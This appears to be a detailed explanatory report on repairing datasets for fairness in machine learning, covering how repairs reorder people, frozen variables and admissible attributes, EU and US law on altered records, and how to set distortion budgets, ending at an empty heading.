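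One way to avoid expert judgement is to compare only people who are identical except for the sensitive attribute. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), an evaluation of fair classification methods, used such a measure and found it too rigid. Similar people are rarely identical, so a method can score well and still treat similar people very differently.

### How repairs reorder people

A small change to a record can reverse a decision if the person is close to the cut-off. Krco and colleagues found that most methods mainly changed predictions that the original model had made with low confidence. Limits on distortion therefore need a separate check on how people's predictions change.

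Goethals and colleagues measured this by comparing how a neural network ranked the members of each group before and after a repair. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. A value of 1 means the order is unchanged, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Dataset | Quantile repair, disadvantaged / advantaged group | Learned Fair Representations, disadvantaged / advantaged group |
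|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
| COMPAS | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.15 / 0.53 |
| Dutch census | 0.99 / 0.99 | −0.01 / 0.00 |
| Law school | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.62 / 0.52 |
| Student performance | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.25 / 0.22 |

Quantile repair preserves ranks on each feature, but a model that combines several features can still rank people differently. On Adult, about 14% of pairs of women swapped places (a tau of 0.73), though some of this could come just from training a second network. The swaps did not reduce overall accuracy, as AUC rose slightly from 0.843 to 0.850. After Learned Fair Representations, by contrast, the AUC within each sex was about 0.50, so the model was no better than chance at telling which women, or which men, had high incomes.

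Reordering members of the same group is sometimes justified, but Goethals and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the original data ranks them unfairly against each other. If employers pay every woman 10% less than an equally educated man, the data still ranks women correctly among themselves, and a separate cut-off for each group is enough to correct the bias. But if employers underpay mothers more than other women, a fair repair has to change the order. Neither this experiment nor Krco and colleagues' included a repair with an explicit distortion budget, so no one has yet measured how much such a budget reduces reordering.

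## What happens when some variables may not be changed?

A distortion budget limits how much a record may change, but some variables are frozen, meaning that they should not be changed at all. A hospital that releases patient records should not change a measured blood pressure, because later studies may rely on the number. A conviction has a legal definition, so a record that no longer matches the court's judgment is wrong. If auditors have confirmed that a borrower defaulted, the lender no longer has the usual reason for changing that label. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that some applications forbid changes to particular features or to the label, and they leave the choice of which variables to freeze to data policy and domain knowledge.

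### Ways to freeze a variable

In Calmon and colleagues' program, an infinite penalty on any change to blood pressure freezes that feature for everyone. Freezing a feature also makes the problem smaller. In the preprint's COMPAS experiment, freezing age, which has three bands, would cut the table from 5,184 entries to 1,728, because two thirds of the possible changes involve age.

In Sohn and colleagues' method, a data holder can try to freeze a feature by setting its budget to zero, but the trained networks may still alter it slightly. It is safer to build the map so that it copies the frozen feature from input to output. The changes to the other features can still depend on the frozen one. Setting δY = 0 freezes the labels and makes the label map unnecessary.

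Quantile repair works on one feature at a time, so the data holder can leave a column unchanged. Reweighing and FairWASP never alter a value, so they work whichever variables are frozen, although FairWASP may delete entire records.

### Frozen labels

Freezing labels makes parity harder to reach because the remaining labels have to change more. In the running example, the budget is the maximum flip probability allowed for any unfrozen label. The first row below gives the earlier result for comparison.

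| Labels that may change | Budget for the 80% rule | Budget for parity |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 0.153 | 0.231 |
| Only group b's | 0.257 | 0.429 |
| Only group a's | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Half of each kind of label in each group | 0.305 | 0.462 |
| None | Impossible | Impossible |

The second row matches the earlier result for a ban on turning positive labels negative, because the only other useful change is to turn group b's negative labels positive. The fourth row could describe a lender whose auditors have confirmed half of the labels. In general, if auditors have confirmed a share f of each kind of label, the budget for the remaining labels must be 1/(1 − f) times as large. With a budget of 0.25, the lender can meet the 80% rule until auditors have confirmed about 39% of the labels, but it cannot reach parity once they have confirmed 8%.

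When all labels are frozen, Calmon and colleagues' program has a solution in this example only if the pairwise dependence limit ε is at least 1, and the original data already meet that limit. Sohn and colleagues' method can still make the predictions less dependent on the group by changing features.

Frozen features are less of a problem for Calmon and colleagues' basic program. They can force the repaired dataset further from the original, but they don't prevent the program from meeting the dependence limit if the labels can change while those features stay fixed. They matter more when later models cannot use the sensitive attribute, because equal label rates then no longer ensure equal selection rates.

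### A frozen feature that depends on the group

If a frozen feature depends on the sensitive attribute, no repair can make the released data independent of that attribute. The dependence of the whole record, measured by ρ, is at least that of the frozen feature, because anyone can look at the frozen column alone. A particular model's predictions can still be independent of the attribute, because changes to other features can cancel the frozen feature's effect.

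Suppose A is 1 for group a and 0 for group b, and the groups are equal in size. Within each group, a frozen feature, Z, is normally distributed with mean A and variance 1. A second feature, W, is standard normal noise, independent of Z and the group. A model scores people by Z + W, so group a scores 1 point higher on average. If the model selects everyone who scores above 0.5, it selects 64% of group a and 36% of group b.

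The repair replaces W with W̃ = W − A, which lowers W by 1 for everyone in group a. The score becomes

Z + W̃ = (Z − A) + W.

Both terms now have the same distribution in each group, so the score is independent of A, and the model selects 36% of each group. But Z is unchanged and its correlation with A is about 0.45, so the ρ of the released data cannot be below that value. Other models may also use the two features differently.

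| Model using the repaired features | Average gap, group a minus group b |
|---|---|
| Z + W̃ | 0 |
| Z alone | 1 |
| W̃ alone | −1 |
| Z − W̃ | 2 |
| Linear regression trained on the original outcome, Z + W | 0.33 |

A model that uses Z alone keeps the whole gap, and with the same cut-off it selects 69% of group a and 31% of group b. The second feature was harmless before the repair but now reveals the group. For a model that scores people by Z − W, the repair doubles the gap from 1 to 2.

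The last row matters most to a data holder who releases data for others to train on. If the true outcome is Z + W and the labels are frozen as well, the repaired features underestimate the outcomes of group a. A newly trained regression therefore puts more weight on Z and less on W̃, which brings back a third of the gap. Lowering W by about 2.2 in group a would shrink the regression's gap to 0.11, but no shift of this kind removes it. If the labels may change, the data holder can replace the outcome with Z + W̃. This lowers the outcome by 1 for everyone in group a, and the regression then learns the fair score exactly.

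The distortion budget applies here too. Lowering W by 1 in group a, which is half the people, changes W by 0.5 on average. If W's budget is only 0.1, the repair can lower W by only 0.2 in group a, and the original model keeps 80% of its gap. Freezing Z also just moves the distortion to another column. For example, a hospital could leave blood pressure as measured and end up with false records of how much its patients exercise.

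An organisation that both repairs the data and makes the decisions can avoid releasing altered values. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) learn a rule for assigning unemployed people in Switzerland to training programmes. They learn the rule from repaired features, then translate its cut-offs back into the original units. Caseworkers could therefore apply it to unaltered records, although the cut-offs will generally differ between groups. Average employment chances were only slightly lower than under a similar rule that ignored fairness.

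### Permission to alter and permission to influence

Whether a variable may be changed is a separate question from whether it should influence decisions. A record of past arrests may have to stay accurate, but a lender or employer may have good reason to ignore it if heavier policing of one group produced many of the arrests. A data holder may also be free to edit a variable that everyone accepts as a fair basis for decisions, such as a rounded estimate of work experience.

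Freezing a variable limits what the repair can change, but the target is still to remove the whole gap between the groups. If the variable is instead treated as a legitimate influence, the part of the gap that it explains may remain. In the running example, suppose 80 people in group a and 20 in group b have a university degree.

| Positive labels | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
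| Without a degree | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| Everyone | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

In both groups, 70% of people with a degree and 20% of people without one have a positive label, so the labels are independent of the group among people with the same education. This condition is called conditional independence. A repair that targets conditional independence would change nothing, while a repair for parity would have to change 30 labels.

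Langbridge and colleagues' optimal-transport repair aims to make the features independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same level of education. They separate structural unfairness, such as unequal access to education, from unfairness in the model, and try to repair only the second. Their condition is sufficient for overall parity only if education is itself independent of the sensitive attribute, although they present it as sufficient on its own. In the table, education explains the entire gap, and the disparate impact ratio is still 0.5.

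### Admissible attributes

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) built a repair around this distinction in *Capuchin*. Their main example is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973, where 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants were admitted. Women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates, and within departments there was a slight bias in their favour. If applicants' choice of department is a fair basis for the difference, department is admissible, meaning that sex may influence admission through it. Every other attribute is inadmissible by default, including hobbies, which can reveal an applicant's sex.

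Their criterion, justifiable fairness, is causal. It requires that switching the sensitive attribute does not change the distribution of decisions when the admissible attributes are forced to fixed values. This must hold for all choices of those values, and also when any other attributes are fixed as well. The criterion is met if every causal path from the sensitive attribute to the decision passes through an admissible attribute.

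Parity can hold even when this rule is violated. In one of their examples, the first department admits 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants, and the second does the reverse. Most men apply to the second department and most women to the first, so the college admits 32% of each sex overall.

To avoid the need for a full causal graph, Salimi and colleagues prove that a simpler condition on the training data is enough:

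Y is independent of the inadmissible attributes, given the admissible ones.

A classifier trained on such data is justifiably fair if it uses all the admissible attributes and its predictions closely follow the probabilities of the labels. Capuchin inserts and deletes whole records until the condition holds, and is designed to make as few changes as possible. The records it keeps retain their original values, so the method works when some variables may not be changed, provided the data holder may delete real records and add made-up ones.

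An example in the paper could describe a department with seven applicants. Three of the five chess players were admitted, and so were both non-players. The repair deletes one admitted applicant from each group and adds a rejected non-player, so that half of each group is admitted. Deleting both non-players would also satisfy the condition, with only two changes, because there would be no one left to compare with the chess players. Minimising the number of changes to a dataset can therefore favour removing a small group entirely.

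The condition is also stricter than justifiable fairness requires. Salimi and colleagues describe a second college where both departments admit exactly the qualified applicants, and half of each sex is qualified. Men have higher admission rates in both departments, but only because qualified men and women chose different departments. The process is justifiably fair. However, if the user lists only department as admissible, qualifications count as inadmissible, and the repair would try to remove their influence on admission. Users therefore have to list every legitimate factor, including those unrelated to the sensitive attribute.

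Dropping the inadmissible attributes before training also satisfies the condition, but it can lower accuracy a lot and doesn't help a data holder who must release every column. On Adult, Salimi and colleagues' most flexible algorithm removed almost half of the discrimination and lowered accuracy by only 1%. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) reports that Capuchin reduced bias about as much as dropping the attributes did, with much higher accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the repair enforced the condition only approximately. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from dependence that the repair was supposed to remove.

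### Copying permitted variables

The method behind fairadapt, which Leininger and colleagues used on the mortgage data, can leave permitted variables unchanged. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, call these resolving variables. The sensitive attribute affects them, but the user judges that effect non-discriminatory.

Suppose sex affects education, and both affect salary. The method goes through the variables in causal order. A woman with more education than 60% of women first receives the education level of a man with more education than 60% of men. She then keeps her salary rank among women with her original education, and receives the salary at that rank among men with her new education. If education is resolving, the method does not change it, and she receives the salary of an equally ranked man with the same education. Any salary gap that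 education causes remains.

The choice of resolving variables also determines which fairness criterion the predictions meet. In Plečko and Meinshausen's simplest cases, having no resolving variables gives demographic parity, and accepting the recorded outcome as fair gives equalized odds. Making the features resolving can give calibration, which means that a given predicted probability is equally reliable for each group.

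A permitted variable that is left unchanged can become a proxy for the group if the labels are also left unchanged. In one of Plečko and Meinshausen's examples, group membership raises a feature by 0.5 and, through that feature, raises the label by 0.25. A resolving variable, which the user has accepted as a legitimate influence, differs between the groups but has no effect on the label. The repair removes the 0.5 from the feature but doesn't change the label. A regression on the repaired data then gives weight to the resolving variable, because it helps identify the people whose labels are still 0.25 higher.

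Plečko and Meinshausen therefore require that the gap in predictions be no larger than the gap that the resolving variables cause in the outcome. They meet this limit by repairing the labels along with the features. A data holder who may not change the labels has to check instead whether models trained on the data exceed the limit.

### Attributes with an unclear role

Many attributes are hard to classify as admissible or inadmissible. A postcode correlates with race, but it may also show that an applicant lives in a town whose main factory is about to close. Treating the postcode as inadmissible removes both kinds of information. In other cases, a legitimate factor is missing from the data. For example, a poor student's high test score may reflect unusual resilience.

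Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, try to recover the legitimate part. Their method, LatentPre, has four main steps and builds on their earlier *CausalPre* (2025), which repairs data for justifiable fairness without needing a causal graph in advance. LatentPre adds a hidden variable, L, that may influence the label and some of the inadmissible attributes but is independent of the sensitive attributes.

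1. Statistical tests find the inadmissible attributes that appear to affect the label directly.
2. The method splits these attributes into two sets that depend on each other as little as possible, given the other attributes, and removes any remaining direct links between the sets.
3. An iterative procedure alternates between estimating each person's value of L and estimating how L relates to the label and to both sets.
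4. The method draws new data from the fitted model, in which only admissible attributes, attributes unrelated to the sensitive ones, and L can influence the label. It then discards L.

The split in the second step is needed to identify L. If the inadmissible attributes formed a single set, many different versions of L would fit the data equally well. Two separate sets and the label provide three sources of evidence about L. Zheng and colleagues prove that, if L does not have too many values, these three sources are enough to determine the model for almost all parameter values, apart from the names of L's values.

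The researchers tested LatentPre on Adult, COMPAS and Census-KDD, a larger census dataset with 28 attributes. To simulate attributes with unclear roles, they moved useful attributes into the inadmissible set, one each in Adult and COMPAS and six in Census-KDD. In a separate test, they deleted the same number of useful attributes. They repaired only the training data and averaged the results of a random forest and a neural network.

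| Dataset | Unclear role: fall in discrimination | Unclear role: loss of AUC | Missing: fall in discrimination | Missing: loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% | 0.2% | 75% | 0.4% |
| COMPAS | 46% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Census-KDD | 77% | 4.2% | 83% | 2.6% |

The discrimination measure here compares the groups' odds of a positive prediction among people with the same admissible attributes. If those attributes explain most of the overall gap between groups, an 80% fall in discrimination can still leave a large gap. On Adult, adding the hidden variable to the method raised utility by up to 14.7% when an attribute's role was unclear and 3.7% when an attribute was missing.

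Zheng and colleagues also ran an adapted version of Capuchin's most flexible algorithm. On Adult and COMPAS, its results were always either less fair than the original data or less accurate than dropping the sensitive and inadmissible attributes. On Census-KDD, it had not finished after 24 hours, while LatentPre took about 43 minutes in its slowest test.

These tests probably favour LatentPre, because the attributes that Zheng and colleagues reclassified or deleted had started out as legitimate. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover useful information, but not that it can separate good information from bad in a real postcode. Postcodes are also difficult because local economic conditions often differ by race, and a variable independent of race can capture only the part of those conditions that does not vary with race. Zheng and colleagues found almost no dependence between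 the estimated L and race or sex, but this mainly confirms that the model had imposed the independence it assumed.

LatentPre also has no distortion budget. It draws new values from the fitted model, so it suits a data holder who is unsure which attributes should influence decisions, but not one who must preserve a particular measurement.

### How far to trust the causal assumptions

No dataset can show which influences are legitimate. Plečko and Meinshausen point out that physical strength might be a resolving variable when an employer hires for manual work but not when a college recruits for an athletics programme. The Berkeley example depends on a similar judgment. If schools or advisers had steered women away from departments with more places, treating department as admissible would leave the effect of that steering in the data.

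The methods also need different amounts of causal knowledge. Capuchin needs only the list of admissible attributes, while Fairadapt needs the whole causal graph and assumes that no unrecorded factor affects two of the graph's variables. Fairadapt also assumes that a person would keep the same rank if their group were different, which no experiment could test. If only this last assumption is wrong, the groups still receive equal predictions once the resolving variables are held fixed, but the repaired record no longer shows what that person's life would have been like in a different group.

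LatentPre estimates the links it needs from the data, and assumes that a cause is always statistically associated with its effect. The first college in Salimi and colleagues' example violates this assumption, because sex affects admission in each department but the effects cancel out overall. If an inadmissible attribute behaved like this, LatentPre's first test would discard it as a source of evidence about L. The method would still block the attribute's direct influence on the label, so the likely result is lower accuracy.

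Bearth and colleagues avoid causal criteria for this reason. They require statistical independence between the sensitive attributes and the programme each person is assigned to, which anyone can check on a sample. They accept that this addresses only the observable part of unfairness, not its causes. A data holder who uses a conditional target can run a similar check by measuring the gap both overall and among people with the same permitted attributes. In the degree example, the overall gap is 30 percentage points and the conditional gap is zero, so reporting only the conditional gap would hide how much disparity the choice of permitted attributes allows.

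## What does the law allow when records are altered?

No statute in the European Union or the United States mentions data repair, and as of December 2026 no court in either place appears to have ruled on it. Data holders have to work from data protection, AI and discrimination rules that legislators wrote for other practices. Under most of these rules, much depends on whether an altered record is used only to train a model or also to decide somebody's application.

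### Accuracy under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires such data to be accurate. Under Article 5(1)(d), organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". A repair deliberately makes some records false, so whether it complies depends largely on what the altered records are used for.

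The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to exam answers in the Nowak case of 2017. A trainee accountant could not use his right to correct inaccurate data to change his wrong answers, because the script's purpose was to record what he knew on the day. By similar reasoning, an altered income in a copy of the data may be accurate enough if the copy is used only to train a model on patterns across thousands of people. The argument is stronger if the data holder keeps the originals, marks the copy as altered and never uses the copy to look anyone up.

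The argument weakens once the copy leaves the organisation, because a recipient might use it for something that needs the true values, such as a study of wages. If names are replaced with codes, the GDPR still covers the copy for anyone who can link the codes to people. Changing a few columns does not exempt the copy either, because the rest of the record may still identify the person.

Altering a record used to make a decision about a person is much harder to defend. Suppose a bank lowers an applicant's income from €40,000 to €35,000 and rejects her on the lower figure. That figure is wrong for the purpose the bank used it for, and Article 16 of the GDPR gives her a right to have it corrected. The bank could reply that €35,000 is an intermediate score calculated from her true income, much as any model rescales its inputs. This is reasonable if the bank stores the true income as her record,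 but it does not let the bank hide the adjustment. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data in an automated decision. If she asked, the bank would have to tell her that it lowered the figure because of her group or, if the repair was randomized, because of a random draw whose odds depended on her group.

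That explanation could itself support a discrimination claim. EU equality law prohibits treating someone less favourably because of their race or sex, both in employment and in access to many services. In the 2011 Test-Achats case, the EU Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on statistics.

Repaired labels raise fewer problems of this kind, because the changes can stay in the training copy.

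### The AI Act's duties for training data

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. It also requires providers (roughly, the organisations that develop a system and put it on the market or into use) to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them.

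These duties can conflict when a repair changes a label that records a default auditors have confirmed, because the change adds an error to close a gap between groups. A provider would struggle to justify that change when reweighing, or a repair that leaves verified labels alone, might work nearly as well. But if a label records a biased official's decision, the label may itself be wrong, and changing it arguably serves both duties.

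The duties also cover test data, which is a good reason to keep an unaltered test set. Providers must document how they labelled and cleaned their data, and that documentation is the natural place to describe a repair map and its budgets.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the date that applies to them generally need to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

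### Sensitive data for correcting bias

The data holder needs to know which group each person belongs to in order to compute a repair. The GDPR prohibits using "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a repair between men and women needs only an ordinary legal basis, while a repair for race or disability also needs an exception.

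The Digital Omnibus adds an exception for processing sensitive personal data in a new Article 4a of the AI Act. The previous exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and deployers, the organisations that use them. It permits processing only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and does not oblige the newly covered organisations to do so. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Commission had proposed a looser test of simple necessity, but lawmakers restored the strict one. The EU's data protection authorities had recommended this in January, the National Law Review reported. The exception is already available, so that providers can correct bias before the duties in Article 10 begin.

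It comes with six conditions, which affect a repair as follows.

| Condition | Consequence for a repair |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work | The data holder should first check whether a map learned from synthetic records is good enough |
| Technical limits on re-use, with strong security and pseudonymisation | The group column cannot go on to serve marketing or research |
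| Strict, documented controls on access | Only authorised staff can compute the repair |
| No other party receives or accesses the sensitive data | The released dataset has to leave out the group column |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | The data holder cannot keep the column indefinitely for future repairs |
| Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary | The data holder should record which alternatives it tried |

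The ban on sharing is a problem for methods designed to produce data for outsiders. Calmon and colleagues leave the sensitive attribute in the dataset, and the theorem behind Zeng and colleagues' label flips requires later models to use it. A data holder relying on Article 4a could use such methods for race or disability only within its own organisation. Even if that column is removed, the repaired features may reveal the group, as the second feature did in the frozen-variable example. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, count as sensitive, so repaired features that reveal ethnicity might too.

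Article 4a covers providers and deployers of AI. A statistics office that only repairs and publishes datasets, as in the setting Sohn and colleagues study, may be neither. It would then need another exception, such as the GDPR's provision for research and statistics.

Using ethnicity to repair each new applicant's features is even harder to justify under Article 4a. The wording does not rule this out, but the organisation would have to process sensitive data for as long as it used the model. A regulator could also ask why a method that needs ethnicity only during training would not be enough.

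A separate EU proposal would make it easier to use personal data for AI. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*, reported that the member states agreed their negotiating position on it in October. The plan was still a proposal in late November, when Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reported that 64% of 114 compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector opposed it.

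### Two kinds of discrimination in US law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both in employment. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), where a company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately.

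The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) summarises the statute's three steps for a disparate-impact claim. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

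A repair could matter at the first step, by shrinking the disparity, or at the third, where a worker might argue that the employer should have trained its model on repaired data. Any loss of accuracy then matters legally, because if the repaired model predicts job performance noticeably worse, the employer can say that it is not equally effective. The worker can answer that biased supervisors wrote the performance ratings used to measure accuracy.

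### Is a group-specific repair disparate treatment?

Repair can be challenged as disparate treatment because the map changes a person's score according to their group. In the earlier credit example, quantile repair lowers a score of 600 in group a to 570 and raises a score of 590 in group b to 620. The person who had the higher score now has the lower one, only because the two are in different groups. If the groups are races, this looks like disparate treatment whatever the motive. The maps of Calmon and colleagues and of Sohn and colleagues also take the group as an input, so they face the same objection.

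Repairing training data can be defended as changing a model's design before it judges anyone, which differs from changing a person's result. The best support for this defense is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better, and the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. The city would have needed strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. But the majority also wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. Training a model on repaired records resembles designing a test. The altered records belong to past applicants, whose results do not change. If the model does not take the group as an input, it applies one rule to all later applicants. A rejected applicant might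 have passed under a model trained on the original data, but had no particular right to that model.

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch, takes a position that would defeat this reply. In its view, even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance, and the victims are the members of the group that loses out. It cites a 2026 Supreme Court decision about voting districts, which concerned government actors, and a dissent from the Court's 2024 refusal to hear a school admissions case. Neither settles what a private employer may do when it trains a model. Even so, a repair is more open to this objection than ordinary test design, because a dependence limit or fairness weight is written proof that the repair was meant to change the groups' outcomes. Public bodies are even more exposed, since the Constitution's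 guarantee of equal protection applies to them directly.

### Using the attribute when judging applicants

The design argument offers little support for a repair that also alters new applicants' features, because the employer then uses each applicant's group to change the record it judges them on. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress banned a very similar practice, in which state employment agencies reported aptitude scores as percentiles within each applicant's racial group. The Act prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs for them or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Quantile repair of job applicants' test scores would do almost exactly that. It is less clear whether a recorded number of years' experience, or a hiring model's output, counts as a test result under the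 Act.

The ban also creates a problem for Zeng and colleagues' label flips, which in effect give each group its own cut-off. A data holder in US employment would have to leave group membership out of the model, and the theorem would then no longer guarantee the result.

The 1991 ban does not list disability, and since 2008 the Americans with Disabilities Act has stated that people cannot claim discrimination under it for not having a disability. A repair for disability, like those Sohn and colleagues tested on the census surveys, therefore carries less legal risk than the same repair for race.

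In credit, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from considering race or sex in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. It also generally bars them from asking for an applicant's race or sex outside mortgage lending. Many lenders therefore lack the race and sex data that a repair needs and would have to estimate it from names and addresses. Using that estimate to alter an applicant's features would still be subject to the ban on considering race or sex.

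### What has changed since April 2025

Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 set a policy of eliminating the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute, so Title VII still contains the three-step test. The changes since then have been to agencies' rules and enforcement.

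In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026 according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Lenders are still liable for disparate treatment, which includes using neutral criteria as proxies for a protected trait, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). They therefore have less legal reason to repair their data, but repairing it is as risky as before. A repair that hides group information in a seemingly neutral feature could support a proxy claim.

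Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* notes that mortgage lenders must still consider the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims.

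In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion would make disparate-impact claims much harder to win. Selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. Crowell & Moring point out that the opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII. Private claims and state-law claims also remain available, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

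The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has also withdrawn its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective 6 July 2026. The guidelines sometimes allowed an employer to take race- or sex-conscious measures if its own analysis found an actual or potential adverse impact. An employer could have cited them to defend a data repair, but Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that good-faith reliance on them is no longer a defence.

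The data needed for a repair may also become scarcer. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to report counts of their workers by race and sex and to keep related records. Even if the federal duty ends, a Colorado law will require some employers to report this data to the state from July 2027, according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*.

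### The status of the 80% rule

The 80% rule only helps agencies decide which disparities to pursue, and has never defined unlawful discrimination. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which contain the rule, a ratio above 0.8 can still show adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not if it is based on small numbers. Repairing a dataset until its labels reach 0.8 therefore gives an employer no immunity, especially since a model trained on those labels can have a lower ratio.

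The guidelines were still in effect in June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional. The EEOC plans to withdraw them. According to the National Law Review, its regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule appears to have been published by early December. The EEOC says the withdrawal would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines, so those agencies could keep using them for a time.

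### Which parts of a repair carry the most risk

The table applies these rules to the parts of a repair when race is the sensitive attribute. The entries are interpretations, because no court has applied the rules to a repair.

| Part of the repair | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels that record someone's decision, such as a loan approval | Easiest to defend, because the original label may be the error | Defensible as model design if the model does not use race, but the Office of Legal Counsel's view would forbid it |
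| Training labels that record a verified fact, such as a default | Best frozen, because changing them adds errors | As above, and lower accuracy makes the model harder to defend as equally effective |
| Training features | Defensible in a separate, marked copy | Defensible as model design, with the same objection |
| Weights of training records | No false values, but computing the weights still uses sensitive data | The weights still depend on race, so the same objection applies |
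| New applicants' features | High risk under the rules on accuracy, sensitive data and equal treatment | Highest risk, and for employment test scores almost certainly unlawful |
| The race column in a released dataset | Must stay out if the data holder relies on Article 4a | No general ban, but many lenders may not collect it |

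## How should the budgets be set?

No formula can set the budgets, because they reflect how much an organisation is willing to alter people's records to narrow a gap between groups. Calmon and colleagues chose their penalties by judgement, and Sohn and colleagues leave the budgets to data policy and domain knowledge. The following procedure combines their advice with checks for problems seen in experiments.

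1. Classify each variable as frozen, limited or free, and record who decided.
2. Put the possible changes on a scale that experts in the field can judge.
3. Set the dependence limit.
4. Check that some repair satisfies all the limits.
5. Compute repairs at several settings, and compare their fairness and accuracy on validation data (records kept out of training for this purpose).
6. Choose one setting by a rule fixed before anyone sees the results.
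7. Confirm the choice on untouched data, for each group and for several models.

### Which variables may change, and how often

Besides frozen variables, there are limited ones, which may change within a budget, and free ones, whose changes do not count as distortion. The reason for each classification matters if no repair fits the limits, because a manager can reconsider a variable frozen out of caution but not one frozen by law. The team should also list the free variables, since someone reading only the budgets could easily miss them. In the 2017 Adult experiment, for example, raising a recorded income from low to high did not count as distortion.

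Experts in lending or criminal justice may struggle to judge an abstract penalty, but they can judge how often a change may happen. A change's highest possible frequency is the budget divided by its penalty. In the COMPAS experiment with a budget of 0.5, moving a person to the neighbouring age band had a penalty of 1, so the map could do this to half the records of any kind if it made no other penalised changes to them. Someone who accepts a budget of 0.5 might well object to giving half of all young defendants the wrong age band. Changing the degree of the charge had a penalty of 2, squared to 4, so the map could do that to at most one record in eight.

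Limits chosen for a demonstration can also become defaults. Giddens and colleagues reused the three probability limits that Calmon and colleagues had set for Adult, applying them to COMPAS as well, where the changes mean something quite different.

Sohn and colleagues gave every feature in a table the same budget, although their method allows separate ones. Equal budgets can permit very different changes. For a categorical feature, the hinge loss under its standard definition is 2 when a person's category switches completely, so a budget of 0.1 lets 5% of people switch. For a numerical feature, the effect of a 0.1 budget depends on the units. In the earlier income example, it allows an average change of $20,000. A team should therefore set each budget separately, in units that an expert would recognise.

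### Setting the dependence limit

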